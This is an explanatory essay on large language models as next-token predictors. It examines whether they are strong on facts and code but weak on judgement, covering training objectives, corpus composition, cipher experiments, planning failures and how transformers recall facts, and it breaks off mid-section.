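# Large language models as predictors of internet text: what follows for facts, code and judgement

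## The argument and how a language model is trained

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers train a model in two stages. In *pretraining*, the first and longest stage, they use trillions of examples to adjust the program's internal numbers so that it predicts the next piece of text as well as it can. The examples come from the *corpus*, a body of text that developers assemble mostly from the web. A model that has had only pretraining is a *base model*. *Post-training* is all the training that follows, on example answers, human preferences or automatically checked results.

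A common argument moves from this description to a forecast of what such models will be good at:

1. A model learns to match the distribution of its corpus. The more often writers continued a given passage in a certain way, the more probability the model gives to that continuation.
2. In that corpus, established facts and working code are frequent and consistent.
3. On questions of judgement (whether to leave a secure job, how to handle a colleague who lies) the corpus holds scattered and often poor opinion.
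4. The model's answer is a kind of average of the text in its corpus.

Therefore a language model is strong on facts and code, and weak on judgement.

The first premise is close to being mathematics, and *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez i Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of it. The second and third are empirical claims about a body of text, which anyone can download and count for a few models. The fourth is vague unless "average" is defined. The conclusion also depends on an unlisted assumption that a model can be no better in a field than the text about that field.

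Jason Wei makes the favourable half of the argument in *Some intuitions about large language models*, a blog post he wrote as a researcher at OpenAI. He argues that a model learns a great many tasks at once by learning to predict the next word. To predict well, it has to give "Copenhagen" a higher probability than "London" after "The capital of Denmark is", and 15 a higher probability than 11 after "3 + 8 + 4 =". It learns grammar, translation and the tone of a film review in the same way, and, he thinks, perhaps some reasoning.

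### Tokens and the probability of a text

A language model predicts *tokens*, each a word or a piece of one. Developers obtain the list of tokens with an algorithm called byte-pair encoding, which began as a method of file compression. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a large text, replaces the most common pair with a new symbol, and repeats. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, run it on the string *abcababc*. The most common pair is *ab*, and replacing it with *d* gives *dcddc*. The most common pair is now *dc*, and replacing it with *e* gives *ede*, which has three symbols instead of eight. Real vocabularies start from about a hundred characters and end with tens of thousands of tokens. Most common words then have their own token, while rare words are split into several.

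Next-token prediction means assigning a probability to every token in the vocabulary, given all the text so far. This may look like a narrow skill, but the chain rule of probability turns it into a general one. For a text made of the tokens x₁ to xₙ,

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". The equation is exact. It holds for any probability distribution over texts whatever, so a program that only ever predicts one token ahead thereby defines a probability for every possible essay, proof or computer program. Nothing in the format confines it to shallow continuations. Whether the probabilities are any good is another matter, and depends on training.

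### What the loss measures

Training requires a measure of how bad each prediction was. For a single token, this is the *surprisal*, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With logarithms to base 2, the surprisal is zero bits if that probability was 1 and one bit if it was one half, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The average surprisal over the corpus is the *cross-entropy loss*. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the surprisals of a text's tokens add up to minus the logarithm of the whole product above. After each batch of text, the training algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers in the direction that lowers the loss.

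An invented example shows what this procedure favours. Suppose that in some corpus the words "The capital of Australia is" occur many times, and that the writers continue with "Canberra" in 90% of cases and with "Sydney", which is wrong, in the other 10%. Treat each name as one token. The costs, in bits, of several possible predictions are these:

| Probability given to Canberra / Sydney | Cost where the text has "Canberra" | Cost where it has "Sydney" | Average cost |
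| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% / 50% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 80% / 20% | 0.322 | 2.322 | 0.522 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.152 | 3.322 | 0.469 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.014 | 6.644 | 0.677 |
| 100% / 0% | 0 | infinite | infinite |

The loss is lowest in the middle row, where the model's probabilities match the proportions in which the writers split, although a geographer would choose the bottom row. Matching the proportions minimises the loss for any split. If a fraction p of the writers put "Canberra" and the model gives it probability q, the average loss is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), and setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives q = p. In this example, raising q above 90% reduces the total loss on the correct documents by less than it increases the total loss on the mistaken ones.

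Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues state the general result that the loss equals the entropy of the data plus the divergence of the model from the data. The *entropy* comes from disagreement among the writers, which no predictor can remove, and in the example it is 0.469 bits. The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the writers' frequencies, and for the 99% prediction it is the remaining 0.208 bits. Only the divergence depends on the model, so lowering the loss moves the model's probabilities towards the writers' frequencies, as far as its capacity allows. No term in the formula measures truth, and ordinary pretraining, as they put it, provides no explicit coupling to the correct answer.

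Premise 1 therefore describes the target well, but it needs one refinement, because the model conditions on all the preceding text, not just the last five words. Suppose half of the Australian sentences appear in reference works, where 99% of writers put "Canberra", and half in casual posts, where 81% do. The overall split is still 90 to 10. But a model that distinguishes the two settings, and predicts 99% in one and 81% in the other, reduces its average loss from 0.469 to about 0.391 bits. The loss therefore favours a model that keeps different kinds of writer distinct over one that blends them. Long passages hardly ever occur twice, so for most contexts the model has no frequencies to copy and has to extrapolate from similar contexts. The theorem identifies the target but does not establish how well the model extrapolates.

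### Sampling and temperature

A trained model yields probabilities, and a separate step turns them into text. The program picks a token, adds it to the passage, computes new probabilities and picks again. It can always take the likeliest token, or it can choose at random according to the probabilities, which is *sampling*. (Common variants sample only from a shortlist of the likeliest tokens.)

*Temperature* adjusts the odds before the draw. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. The Canberra model answers "Sydney" 10% of the time at T = 1, about 1.2% at T = 0.5, and 25% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the program always gives the *mode*, the most frequent answer, which here is Canberra.

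A model that has learned the writers' error rate perfectly can therefore answer without errors if most writers were right. If 60% of them had written "Sydney", the same setting would always have produced the wrong city. In both cases the program draws one answer from a distribution or picks the most probable one. It doesn't average the answers, which already makes premise 4 doubtful as literally stated.

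### What a corpus contains

Premises 2 and 3 concern the training corpus, and "the internet" is a poor description of it. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes the training data for its Olmo models. Its report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes both the pool of text its researchers collected and the mix they trained on.

| Source | Tokens collected | Tokens in the training mix | Share of the mix |
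| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web pages (Common Crawl, a public archive of the web) | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic documents from PDF files | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Code from GitHub | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.89% |
| Web pages on mathematics | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.56% |
| Scientific preprints with their formulas | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.86% |
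| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |

The developers repeated code about three times over and mathematical pages more than four, so both take up more tokens in the mix than in the pool. Wikipedia makes up one part in 2,500, so if the model can name the capital of Australia, it probably learned this mostly from other pages.

The Olmo team built the web portion from 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls. Filters for spam, adult sites, odd lengths, stray symbols and languages other than English cut these to 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, and the final mix draws on 3.15 billion, or about one in eighty of the original documents. Two thirds of the documents that passed the first filters were exact copies. Removing them changes what "frequent" means in premise 2, because a press release that a thousand sites reprint word for word now counts once,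 while a fact that a thousand people state in their own words still counts a thousand times.

A small classifier next gives each page a quality score. It was trained to distinguish explanatory answers and chatbot conversations from a sample of ordinary web pages, so a high score means that a page resembles a helpful explanation. Nobody checks whether the page is correct. The developers then repeat the higher-scoring pages and drop the lower-scoring ones. In their illustrative curve, the bottom 40% of pages are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times.

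To set the balance between topics, the team trained many tiny models on different mixes, scored them on a suite of tests, and calculated which mix had the best predicted scores. The tests had answer keys and leaned towards science, medicine, mathematics and code. The resulting mix contained much more science and software than the web does. Facts and code are plentiful in such a corpus partly because people write a lot about them, and partly because developers tune the mix to do well on tests of them. The procedure favours text on matters without an answer key only by accident.

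Between this main stage and a last one that adds long documents, Olmo 3 also trains on 100 billion tokens in a stage the team calls midtraining. The model still learns by next-token prediction, but on more carefully selected text. Going by the labels in the report, nearly three fifths of this text is synthetic, meaning that a program, usually another language model, wrote or rewrote it. One component began as Reddit threads. The team picked forums on academic subjects and had an OpenAI model turn posts and comments into multiple-choice questions. At this stage, Olmo 3 trains on those questions, which came to 5.9 billion tokens, instead of the original threads.

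Newer corpora go further in the same direction. The German consortium behind the model Soofi S publishes a full breakdown of its training data. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) give the first and longest phase as 50.3% English web text, 14.6% code, 10.4% reasoning material, 8.0% academic and encyclopedic text, 7.2% German text, 6.0% mathematics and 3.5% instructions with answers. They list more than four trillion tokens of medium-quality web pages but use none of them. From one web collection, they use more model-written rephrasings of good pages (10.9% of the phase) than good pages in the original (8.0%). Books are not listed separately but are included, along with reports and papers, in text from PDF files. The Korean *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) lists books as an ingredient but doesn't give their share.

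The chipmaker NVIDIA supplies much of this material. Its report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) puts web text, filtered or synthetic, at about 49% of the first 15 trillion training tokens and 38% of the last 5 trillion. It also describes two additions relevant to the argument. The first is a set of factual questions that a language model wrote from Wikipedia articles. Adding them near the end of a smaller model's pretraining raised its score on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, from 40.24 to 50.16. The second is a set of multiple-choice questions about moral situations, to which a larger model added written-out reasoning. A 2026 corpus can therefore contain deliberate exercises in moral judgement as well as text that people happened to post. This qualifies premise 3 but does not refute it, because the report gives no measure of the moral exercises' effect.

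These figures may not generalise to other models. The open corpora resemble one another partly because they share sources. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that about 70% of the corpus for another recent model comes from NVIDIA's public datasets, and Soofi S draws on the same collections. Most developers disclose much less. Many models are *open-weight*, which means that the developer publishes the finished internal numbers, but the guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) warns that open weights do not mean open data. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documentation of 41 releases, 27 of them open-weight and the rest more fully open. It found that 37 adequately disclosed the size of the corpus, but only three adequately disclosed its composition by domain, and all three were among the more fully open releases. For commercial models whose makers publish neither weights nor data,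 any statement of the corpus's composition is a guess based on other models.

### Post-training

The models that the public uses have all been through further training, which takes four main forms. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model still learns to predict the next token, but the text consists of requests paired with good answers. In *preference training*, people, or a model standing in for them, compare answers to the same request, and training raises the probability of answers like the preferred ones. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model makes many attempts at a problem, each attempt is checked automatically (with a unit test for code or a reference solution for mathematics), and training makes the successful kind of attempt more likely. *Distillation* trains one model to reproduce the outputs or the probabilities of others. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes a sequence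 of supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks, and distillation from more than ten specialist teachers.

These methods change the target. A base model that puts "Sydney" at 10% has done its job; a checker that accepts only "Canberra" pushes the figure towards zero, whatever the writers did. (Post-training also tends to concentrate a model's answers where no checker exists.)

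Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues looked for this change in sixteen open-weight models. They tracked each model's certainty about its eventual answer, and the probability it gave to the right answer, as it worked through a problem in writing. In base models, the two did not reliably rise together. After supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning they generally did, and the researchers saw this link form when they fine-tuned a model themselves. The link was weaker on problems too hard for the model. Three of the four sets of problems were in mathematics and the fourth was in school science, subjects in which somebody can write down the right answer before training begins.

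## What a training objective tells us about ability

Pretraining moves a model's probabilities towards the habits of the people who wrote its corpus. People often infer from this one task which other tasks the model will do well or badly. Some biologists reason similarly when they attribute lower back pain to humans walking on two legs with a mammalian body that evolved for walking on four. That history explains where the trouble lies, but it doesn't imply that humans can't walk.

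McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, borrow this example and make a method of it. They call it the *teleological approach*, from the Greek word for a goal: describe the task, the data and the architecture that shaped a system, then work out what such a system should find hard. (Autoregression is another name for predicting each item in a sequence from the items before it.)

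### Three forecasts

Suppose a user gives a model a message in code and asks for the plain text. The model should find the output with the highest probability given the input. By Bayes' rule,

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor measures how well a candidate fits the coded message. The second measures how common the candidate is as a piece of text, whatever the message was. A simple code has exactly one correct decoding, so for a perfect decoder the first factor is zero for every other candidate and the second cannot matter. But a trained model only estimates the fit, and its estimates are noisy. Say it rates the fit of the right answer at 0.9 and that of a wrong one at 0.05, and the wrong one is a hundred times more common as a sentence. The products stand at 0.9 to 5, and the model gives the wrong answer.

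McCoy and colleagues derive three predictions from this. A model should be more accurate when the correct answer is likely text, even if the task has nothing to do with likelihood. It should be more accurate on tasks that are common in the corpus, because more examples make its estimates of fit less noisy. It should also sometimes be more accurate when the input is likely text, though they expect this effect to be weaker because neural networks usually cope with new inputs of a familiar kind.

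### Results on the models of 2023 and 2024

Researchers tested five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0) on eleven tasks, including counting, sorting, multiplying, reversing a list of words, forming acronyms and decoding ciphers. Most of these have a short mechanical procedure that works for any words. A *shift cipher*, for example, replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so a shift of 1 turns "how" into "ipx".

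The likely sentences came from a news service. To make unlikely ones, the researchers had a language model swap some words for improbable but grammatical ones, and then shuffled everything between the first word and the last. A typical likely sentence was "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" and its unlikely counterpart was "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4's accuracy changed as follows:

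| Task | What varies | Likely or common case | Unlikely or rare case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decoding a shift-13 cipher | the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Swapping each article with the word before it | the answer | 83% | 2% |
| Encoding in a shift-13 cipher | the input | 21% | 11% |
| Translating into Pig Latin, a children's word game | the version of the game | 42% | 23% |

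GPT-4's mistakes also fit the theory. In decoding a sentence about people whose names "were chanted for security reasons", it replaced "chanted" with "changed". Asked to decode a shift of 10, which it could barely do, it once produced the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. A system that can't estimate how well an answer matches the coded text can rely only on how likely the answer is as text, and famous quotations are very likely.

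The clearest evidence for the effect of task frequency comes from comparing the 25 possible shifts in a shift cipher. Web forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle hints, Julius Caesar used 3, and 1 is the obvious choice for explaining the idea. These are the three most common shifts in C4, a public corpus of web text, where 13 is over a hundred times as common as 12. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages at each of these three shifts and under 3% at every other shift. The pattern can't be explained by the fact that encoding and decoding are the same operation at 13, because that isn't true of 1 or 3. The size of the shift can't explain it either, because GPT-4 failed at 2. A person who can undo shifts of 1 and 3 can also undo 2, so GPT-4 had evidently not learned the general procedure, or could not use it when answering immediately. Claude 3 did well on some of the rare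 shifts, so it may have had something closer to a general procedure, but its accuracy also jumped at 13.

Other pairs of tasks gave similar results. All five models were better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse order, which is about 150 times rarer in web text. Three of them were much better at applying the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, (9/5)x + 32, than (7/5)x + 31, which has no use. The input mattered little in most tasks. The exception was recalling public figures' birthdays, which can't be worked out from a name and so must have appeared in the training data.

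McCoy and colleagues predict only that some tasks will be harder than others for a language model, not that a model can't do them. In most experiments they asked for an answer directly, with no special prompting, which they defend because both halves of each comparison got the same treatment. When they let GPT-4 work through ciphers step by step, its accuracy rose but the gaps remained. They also expect a model that can run code to do well on their tasks.

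McCoy and colleagues' evidence is weaker on the role of next-token prediction itself. All five models had also been through post-training, which the researchers set aside on the conjecture that pre-training, the longer stage, matters more. They also concede that any system that models text would probably favour likely sentences, and any statistical learner would do better on common tasks. Their experiments therefore show that frequency and accuracy are linked, but not that predicting one token at a time causes the link.

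### Reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested it on some of the same tasks. It did far better than older models on the rare ones. Older models had trouble forming an acronym from the second letter of each word, but o1 scored 99.9%, against 100% with first letters. It was still more accurate when the correct answer was a more likely sentence. On shift ciphers, its accuracy fell from 92% for the most likely sentences to 47% for the least likely.

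Scores close to 100% can hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with *i*, o1 sorted it into alphabetical order substantially better than into reverse order. It decoded shift 12 less accurately than shift 13, but only when the answer was an unlikely sentence. It also used far more hidden reasoning tokens for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, despite nearly identical scores. The researchers offer two explanations. The reasoning is itself generated text and may drift towards likely wording, or the model may tend to select a line of reasoning that ends in a plausible answer.

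DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model whose reasoning users can read, gives the second explanation some support. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), R1 decoded a shift cipher correctly but kept questioning the result because it "does not make sense in English". It then failed all five attempts to encode a message with a shift of 3. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, failed when the hidden message was made of random nonsense words. Five runs of a single query are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the o1 results.

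Reasoning seems to make a skill more general. The Atbash cipher, which swaps *a* with *z*, *b* with *y* and so on, is less common in training text than shift ciphers. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini did much better on it than the larger GPT-4o, but not as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even after reinforcement learning, models can repeat familiar text when they should be reasoning. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two models trained this way on premises that contradicted what they had memorised. The larger model's score fell from 74.8% to 41.2% and the smaller's from 64.2% to 36.0%, and both tended to recite the familiar fact instead of applying the new premise. Both models are very small, though, with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters.

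Nobody seems to have repeated the original design on a 2026 model. The nearest test is *The Illusion of What If* (2026), which grades long answers about counterfactual scenarios. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 came first and second, but every model was far from perfect, and all did better on scientific and technical scenarios. The test does not vary how likely the right answer is as text, so some of the errors may come from the difficulty of the questions. It is reasonable to expect an effect in the same direction in current models, but its size is unknown.

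### Predicting a text and imitating its writer

In a blog post, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argues against the claim that a model that learns to imitate human text can't become more capable than the humans who wrote it. Prediction can take much more skill than imitation, because a predictor has to give a high probability to the exact text that a particular person wrote, while an imitator only has to produce text that could pass for a person's. For example, if someone makes up the words "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo", an imitator can invent any other gibberish, but a predictor would need extraordinary knowledge of the speaker to give "mongo" a probability of even 20%.

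His other examples are of text that is harder to predict than to write. The web probably contains a list of numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The person who wrote "3233 = 61 × 53" only had to multiply, but a program that predicts the line from left to right has to factor 3233. Other pages print a *hash*, a scrambled code that is easy to compute from a text and practically impossible to reverse, followed by the text itself, so a predictor would have to reverse the hash. Scientists write the results section of a paper after seeing what happened in the experiment, which a predictor has to anticipate. Predicting which mistake someone will make requires a good model of that person, though making the mistake takes no such understanding. Much published text also took hours or days to write, while the model gets a fixed number of computing steps for each token.

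These examples show that the objective doesn't stop rewarding improvement at the human level, since a model could match the ability of every writer in the corpus and still have a lot of loss left to remove. They don't show what any actual model will learn, and Yudkowsky himself says that GPT will not factor large numbers. A commenter on the post objects that a real predictor has limited capacity and will use it where it removes the most error, not on random slips, just as a sensible person doesn't spend years trying to predict lottery numbers.

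Training can give a model very little incentive to learn a rare skill. Suppose a skill saves 20 bits each time it applies, but applies once in ten million tokens. Learning it lowers the average loss by two millionths of a bit per token, and using the same capacity for something else will usually lower the loss more.

In his reply, Yudkowsky restates the post's aim more narrowly, as refuting the inference from "we train it to imitate human text" to "it can't become smarter than that text". The commenter agrees that this inference fails but still rejects some of the steps in Yudkowsky's argument. Whether models actually outperform the people they learned from has to be tested by experiment, and depends partly on how a model combines what it learned from many writers.

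### A guarantee for longer passages

The line about 3233 is hard to predict because it gives the product before the primes, though the writer started with the primes and multiplied them. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, use factoring to show the limit of an otherwise encouraging theorem. They ask whether a model trained on one token at a time will also get the next *k* tokens right as a whole, so that its brackets close and its equations balance.

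A *distinguisher* is a program that reads a passage and the *k* tokens after it and outputs 0 or 1. For example, it might output 1 whenever a calculation contains an error. Its *advantage* is the difference between how often it outputs 1 on the model's continuations and on the real ones. The theorem concerns recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time while updating a working memory. For any window *k*, tolerance ε and maximum distinguisher size, minimising the next-token loss yields a network against which no distinguisher up to that size has an advantage above ε. This succeeds with a probability of at least 0.9 and requires trying only two model sizes. The network's size grows polynomially with *k* and 1/ε, and does not depend on the length of the document.

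The proof shows that any detectable flaw can be used to lower the loss. Suppose a distinguisher has advantage α. The correction multiplies the model's probability for each block of *k* tokens by e^(−α) if the distinguisher outputs 1 on that block, then rescales the probabilities. The corrected model shows the flaw less often. Cao and Vempala show that its average loss is lower by at least α²/4k and that a slightly larger network can carry out the correction. So if a slightly larger network can't reduce the loss by ε²/4k, no distinguisher has an advantage above ε, and nobody has to identify the flaws to establish this. The loss can fall by that amount only a limited number of times before it reaches its minimum, so most choices of network size succeed.

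Training a model to predict single tokens also penalises incoherence over longer stretches, which removes one reason for pessimism about what these models can learn. If a corpus contains correct multi-step calculations and a small program can check them, a model that actually minimises the loss will produce calculations that almost always pass the check.

However, the theorem relies on strong assumptions. It applies to recurrent networks, whereas most current language models are transformers. It also assumes that training finds the minimum, and gives no estimate of how many documents this would take. The network may be compact, but its running time can grow exponentially with *k*. Factoring shows why this is probably unavoidable, because a small program can check a factorisation by multiplying, but mathematicians know of no fast way to factor large numbers.

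The guarantee also concerns how well a model predicts the corpus, including its mistakes, as in the Canberra and Sydney example. The advantage is an average over passages drawn from the training distribution, so situations that are very rare there barely affect it. A model could fail on every shift-12 message and still satisfy the theorem, so GPT-4's results on ciphers don't contradict it.

### When the objective fails to teach planning

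Critics of next-token prediction often point out that errors accumulate. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has a nearly 87% chance of containing an error (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) argues that the deeper problem is that training may not always produce a model this accurate. A model with such a low error rate has already learned to predict well, and a separate check could catch its errors and send it back a few steps.

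Their doubt is about *teacher-forcing*, the standard way of training a model on a known answer. As the model learns to predict each token, it receives the correct tokens that come before, even if it would have written different ones. On some tasks, these earlier tokens reveal too much of the answer.

One test of whether a model can plan ahead is a simple path-finding puzzle. Several paths of equal length lead out from a central point, and the model receives a shuffled list of all the connections, the starting point and a goal at the end of one path. It has to write out the path to the goal. In a tiny version, the connections are S–A, A–B, S–C and C–D and the goal is D, so the answer is S, C, D. Working backwards from D makes this easy. In training, however, the model is given the earlier points of the correct answer when it predicts the next one. Once it has been given C, it can find D by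 looking up which point follows C, without using the goal. Only the first step, from S to C rather than A, requires looking ahead.

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the look-up the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's unconscious cues. They argue that the model learns the cheat quickly and then learns nothing more from the later steps. It has to learn the whole backward search from the first step alone. This is very difficult because a search with one faulty part gives answers no better than a search with every part faulty.

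The experiments support this. The researchers trained three models on 200,000 puzzles each: a small transformer starting from scratch, the pretrained GPT-2 large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. All three reached perfect accuracy on their training puzzles. On new puzzles of the same shape, they did no better than picking a path at random, scoring about 50% with two paths and 20% with five. When the researchers supplied a wrong first step, the models almost always followed that path to its end, as a model using the cheat would.

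Two changes to the training confirmed the diagnosis. The first reversed the answers in the training data so that they ran from the goal to the start, and even models trained from scratch then learned the task. The second replaced the revealed part of the answer with uninformative filler, so the model had to work out every step from the puzzle. This usually made the task too hard to learn, but on some of the easier puzzles the models now succeeded, including at the first step.

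A theorem about long-range coherence is consistent with an experiment in which models fail at a five-step path, because the theorem applies to a model that has reached the minimum loss over the whole distribution. Training reached that minimum only on the 200,000 examples. On each new puzzle, a model that guesses among five paths has a loss of log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, on the first step, which is far above the lowest possible loss.

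*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) explains that the puzzle was meant as a counter-example to the belief that next-token prediction suffices for learning any task. One clean failure is enough to refute that belief, but it doesn't show that large models can't plan. The models were small, they trained on this puzzle with no working shown, and the failure disappears when the easy steps come first. A model that reasons in writing can trace the path back from the goal before it answers, and Bachmann and Nagarajan accept earlier results showing that worked steps can make such tasks learnable. They also conjecture that models trained by teacher-forcing would write dull stories, introducing a conflict without having planned the backstory that resolves it, but they offer no experiment and say that one would be hard to design.

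### Comparisons instead of ceilings

Inferences from the training objective have worked best when comparing two versions of a task that differ in one respect, such as decoding ciphers with shifts of 13 and 12. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) made another such comparison. It trained small models to find shortest paths, using worked solutions in different styles. Next-token predictors should learn better from solutions in which each step is easy to predict from the last, even if those solutions are longer, and the models did. Writing every step twice slightly reduced accuracy, so length alone does not explain the result.

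Such forecasts also have to account for every stage of training. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes transformers trained to tell whether a string of 50 bits contains an odd number of ones. The training data mixed bare answers with long worked solutions. Next-token prediction followed by reinforcement learning did better than next-token prediction alone, so a limit inferred from the first stage would not have held for the finished model.

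The comparison in the common argument is much looser. Naming a capital city and advising someone on whether to leave a secure job differ in how often the corpus covers them and how far its writers agree, but also in whether anyone can check the answer and what makes an answer good. It isn't even clear that the corpus covers capital cities more often, since people frequently ask for advice online. The usual replies are also high-probability text, so by the reasoning of McCoy and colleagues, a model should produce the usual advice easily. Whether that advice is any good depends on the people who wrote it and on what post-training does with it, neither of which the training objective determines.

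## Why established facts are recalled well

Thousands of web pages name the capital of Australia, in many different sentences, and most of them agree. A fact with all three properties is *well represented* in the corpus, and each property helps a model recall the fact for a different reason.

The number of mentions matters because training can raise the probability of the right name at each one. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) think it plausible that the capital of the United States appears a thousand times in Wikipedia and a million times in Common Crawl.

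Variety of wording matters because a model that sees a fact in only one sentence can lower its loss by memorising that sentence. If a hundred writers each put the fact differently, the fact is all that their sentences share, and storing it once lowers the loss on all of them. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) describes training an Olmo model with 7 billion *parameters* (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on blog posts, forum answers and textbook passages that various language models wrote around a set of facts. Accuracy rose with the amount of text the writing model had produced, with a correlation of 0.68 across eleven cases, but showed no link with that model's size. Background knowledge helped about as much as paraphrases.

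Agreement matters too, but the right answer doesn't need a majority if the errors are scattered. Suppose only 30% of writers give the right date for a battle and the other 70% divide equally among ten wrong dates. Each wrong date gets 7%, so the right one is still the most common, and a model at temperature zero always gives it. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) warns that a model can therefore look more accurate than it is in experiments that compare the truth with one error at a time. The paper compares the right answer with all the wrong ones together, using models trained on corpora where each problem appeared once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The models put about 55% of the probability on the right answer, but only 43% when the errors followed a rule they could learn. Errors that many people copy from one another, such as popular misconceptions,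 are therefore more dangerous than random slips.

Models also give some sources more weight. *Formality is Favored* (2024) reports that when training texts conflict, models tend to learn the version from newspapers and scientific reports. The paper suggests this is because such texts more often agree with the rest of the corpus.

### How a network looks up a fact

A language model has no separate database of facts. A transformer turns each token into a *vector*, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two updates to every vector:

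new vector = old vector + attention update + MLP update

The *attention* update brings in information from earlier tokens. The *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) update uses a small network within the layer to process each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the program computes the next-token probabilities from the final token's vector.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the point where a fact enters this computation. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded every vector. Then they ran each prompt again with random noise added to the vectors for the subject, here "Space Needle". Across 1,000 statements, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. In a third run they kept the noise but restored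 a single clean vector. Restoring the layer 15 vector at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. When they restored the two kinds of update separately, the MLP update at this token recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention update only 1.6.

They concluded that an MLP in the middle layers works like a lookup table. The subject's vector supplies a key *k*, and multiplying it by a matrix *W* gives a value *v* that carries the subject's properties. If this is right, changing one pair of key and value should change one fact. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researchers computed a suitable new value *v*\* for its key *k*\* and replaced *W* with

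W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

where Λ is proportional to v\* − Wk\*, the difference between the desired value and the current one. The matrix C summarises which keys are common in ordinary text, so that the change disturbs other entries as little as possible. On a test of 10,000 statements, the model gave the target answer 22.2% of the time before such an edit and 99.8% afterwards.

A successful edit doesn't prove that the fact was stored where the edit was made. Edits to other parts of the network can also change the fact, as Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) note in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They instead studied how GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J retrieve facts, using about 1,200 prompts for each model that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" with the answer "Apple".

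A model begins retrieving a fact at the subject's name. As the layers process the name, the vector at its last token comes to encode many related words, which for "Iron Man" include *Marvel*, *Ultron*, *armor* and *Stark*. Nearly half of the fifty words this vector encoded most strongly also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The early MLP layers supply most of these matching words. Switching off ten of these layers in GPT-2 cut the proportion of matches by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

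The relation, "is owned by", then reaches the last token of the prompt, where the prediction forms. Geva and colleagues established the order by stopping the last token from attending to other words, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the relation lowered the probability of the answer by 35–45% in earlier layers, and blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60% in later ones.

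Finally, attention extracts the property that fits the relation. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, at least one attention update ranked the eventual answer above every other token. Before this step, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the words encoded at the subject, so its selection depends heavily on the relation.

Recalling facts about a name takes an extra step when the name spans several tokens. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an example in which an MLP first combines "Michael" and "Jordan" into one feature, which then activates *plays basketball* and *Chicago Bulls player*.

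This account may not hold for every model design. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed the importance of early MLPs in GPT-type models but found facts more concentrated in attention in the Qwen models. GPT-2 and GPT-J are also very small by current standards.

### How many facts fit in a model

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies of invented people to measure how much knowledge a model can hold. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses the same kind of text, because a model can predict an invented person's details only from what it has learned about that person.

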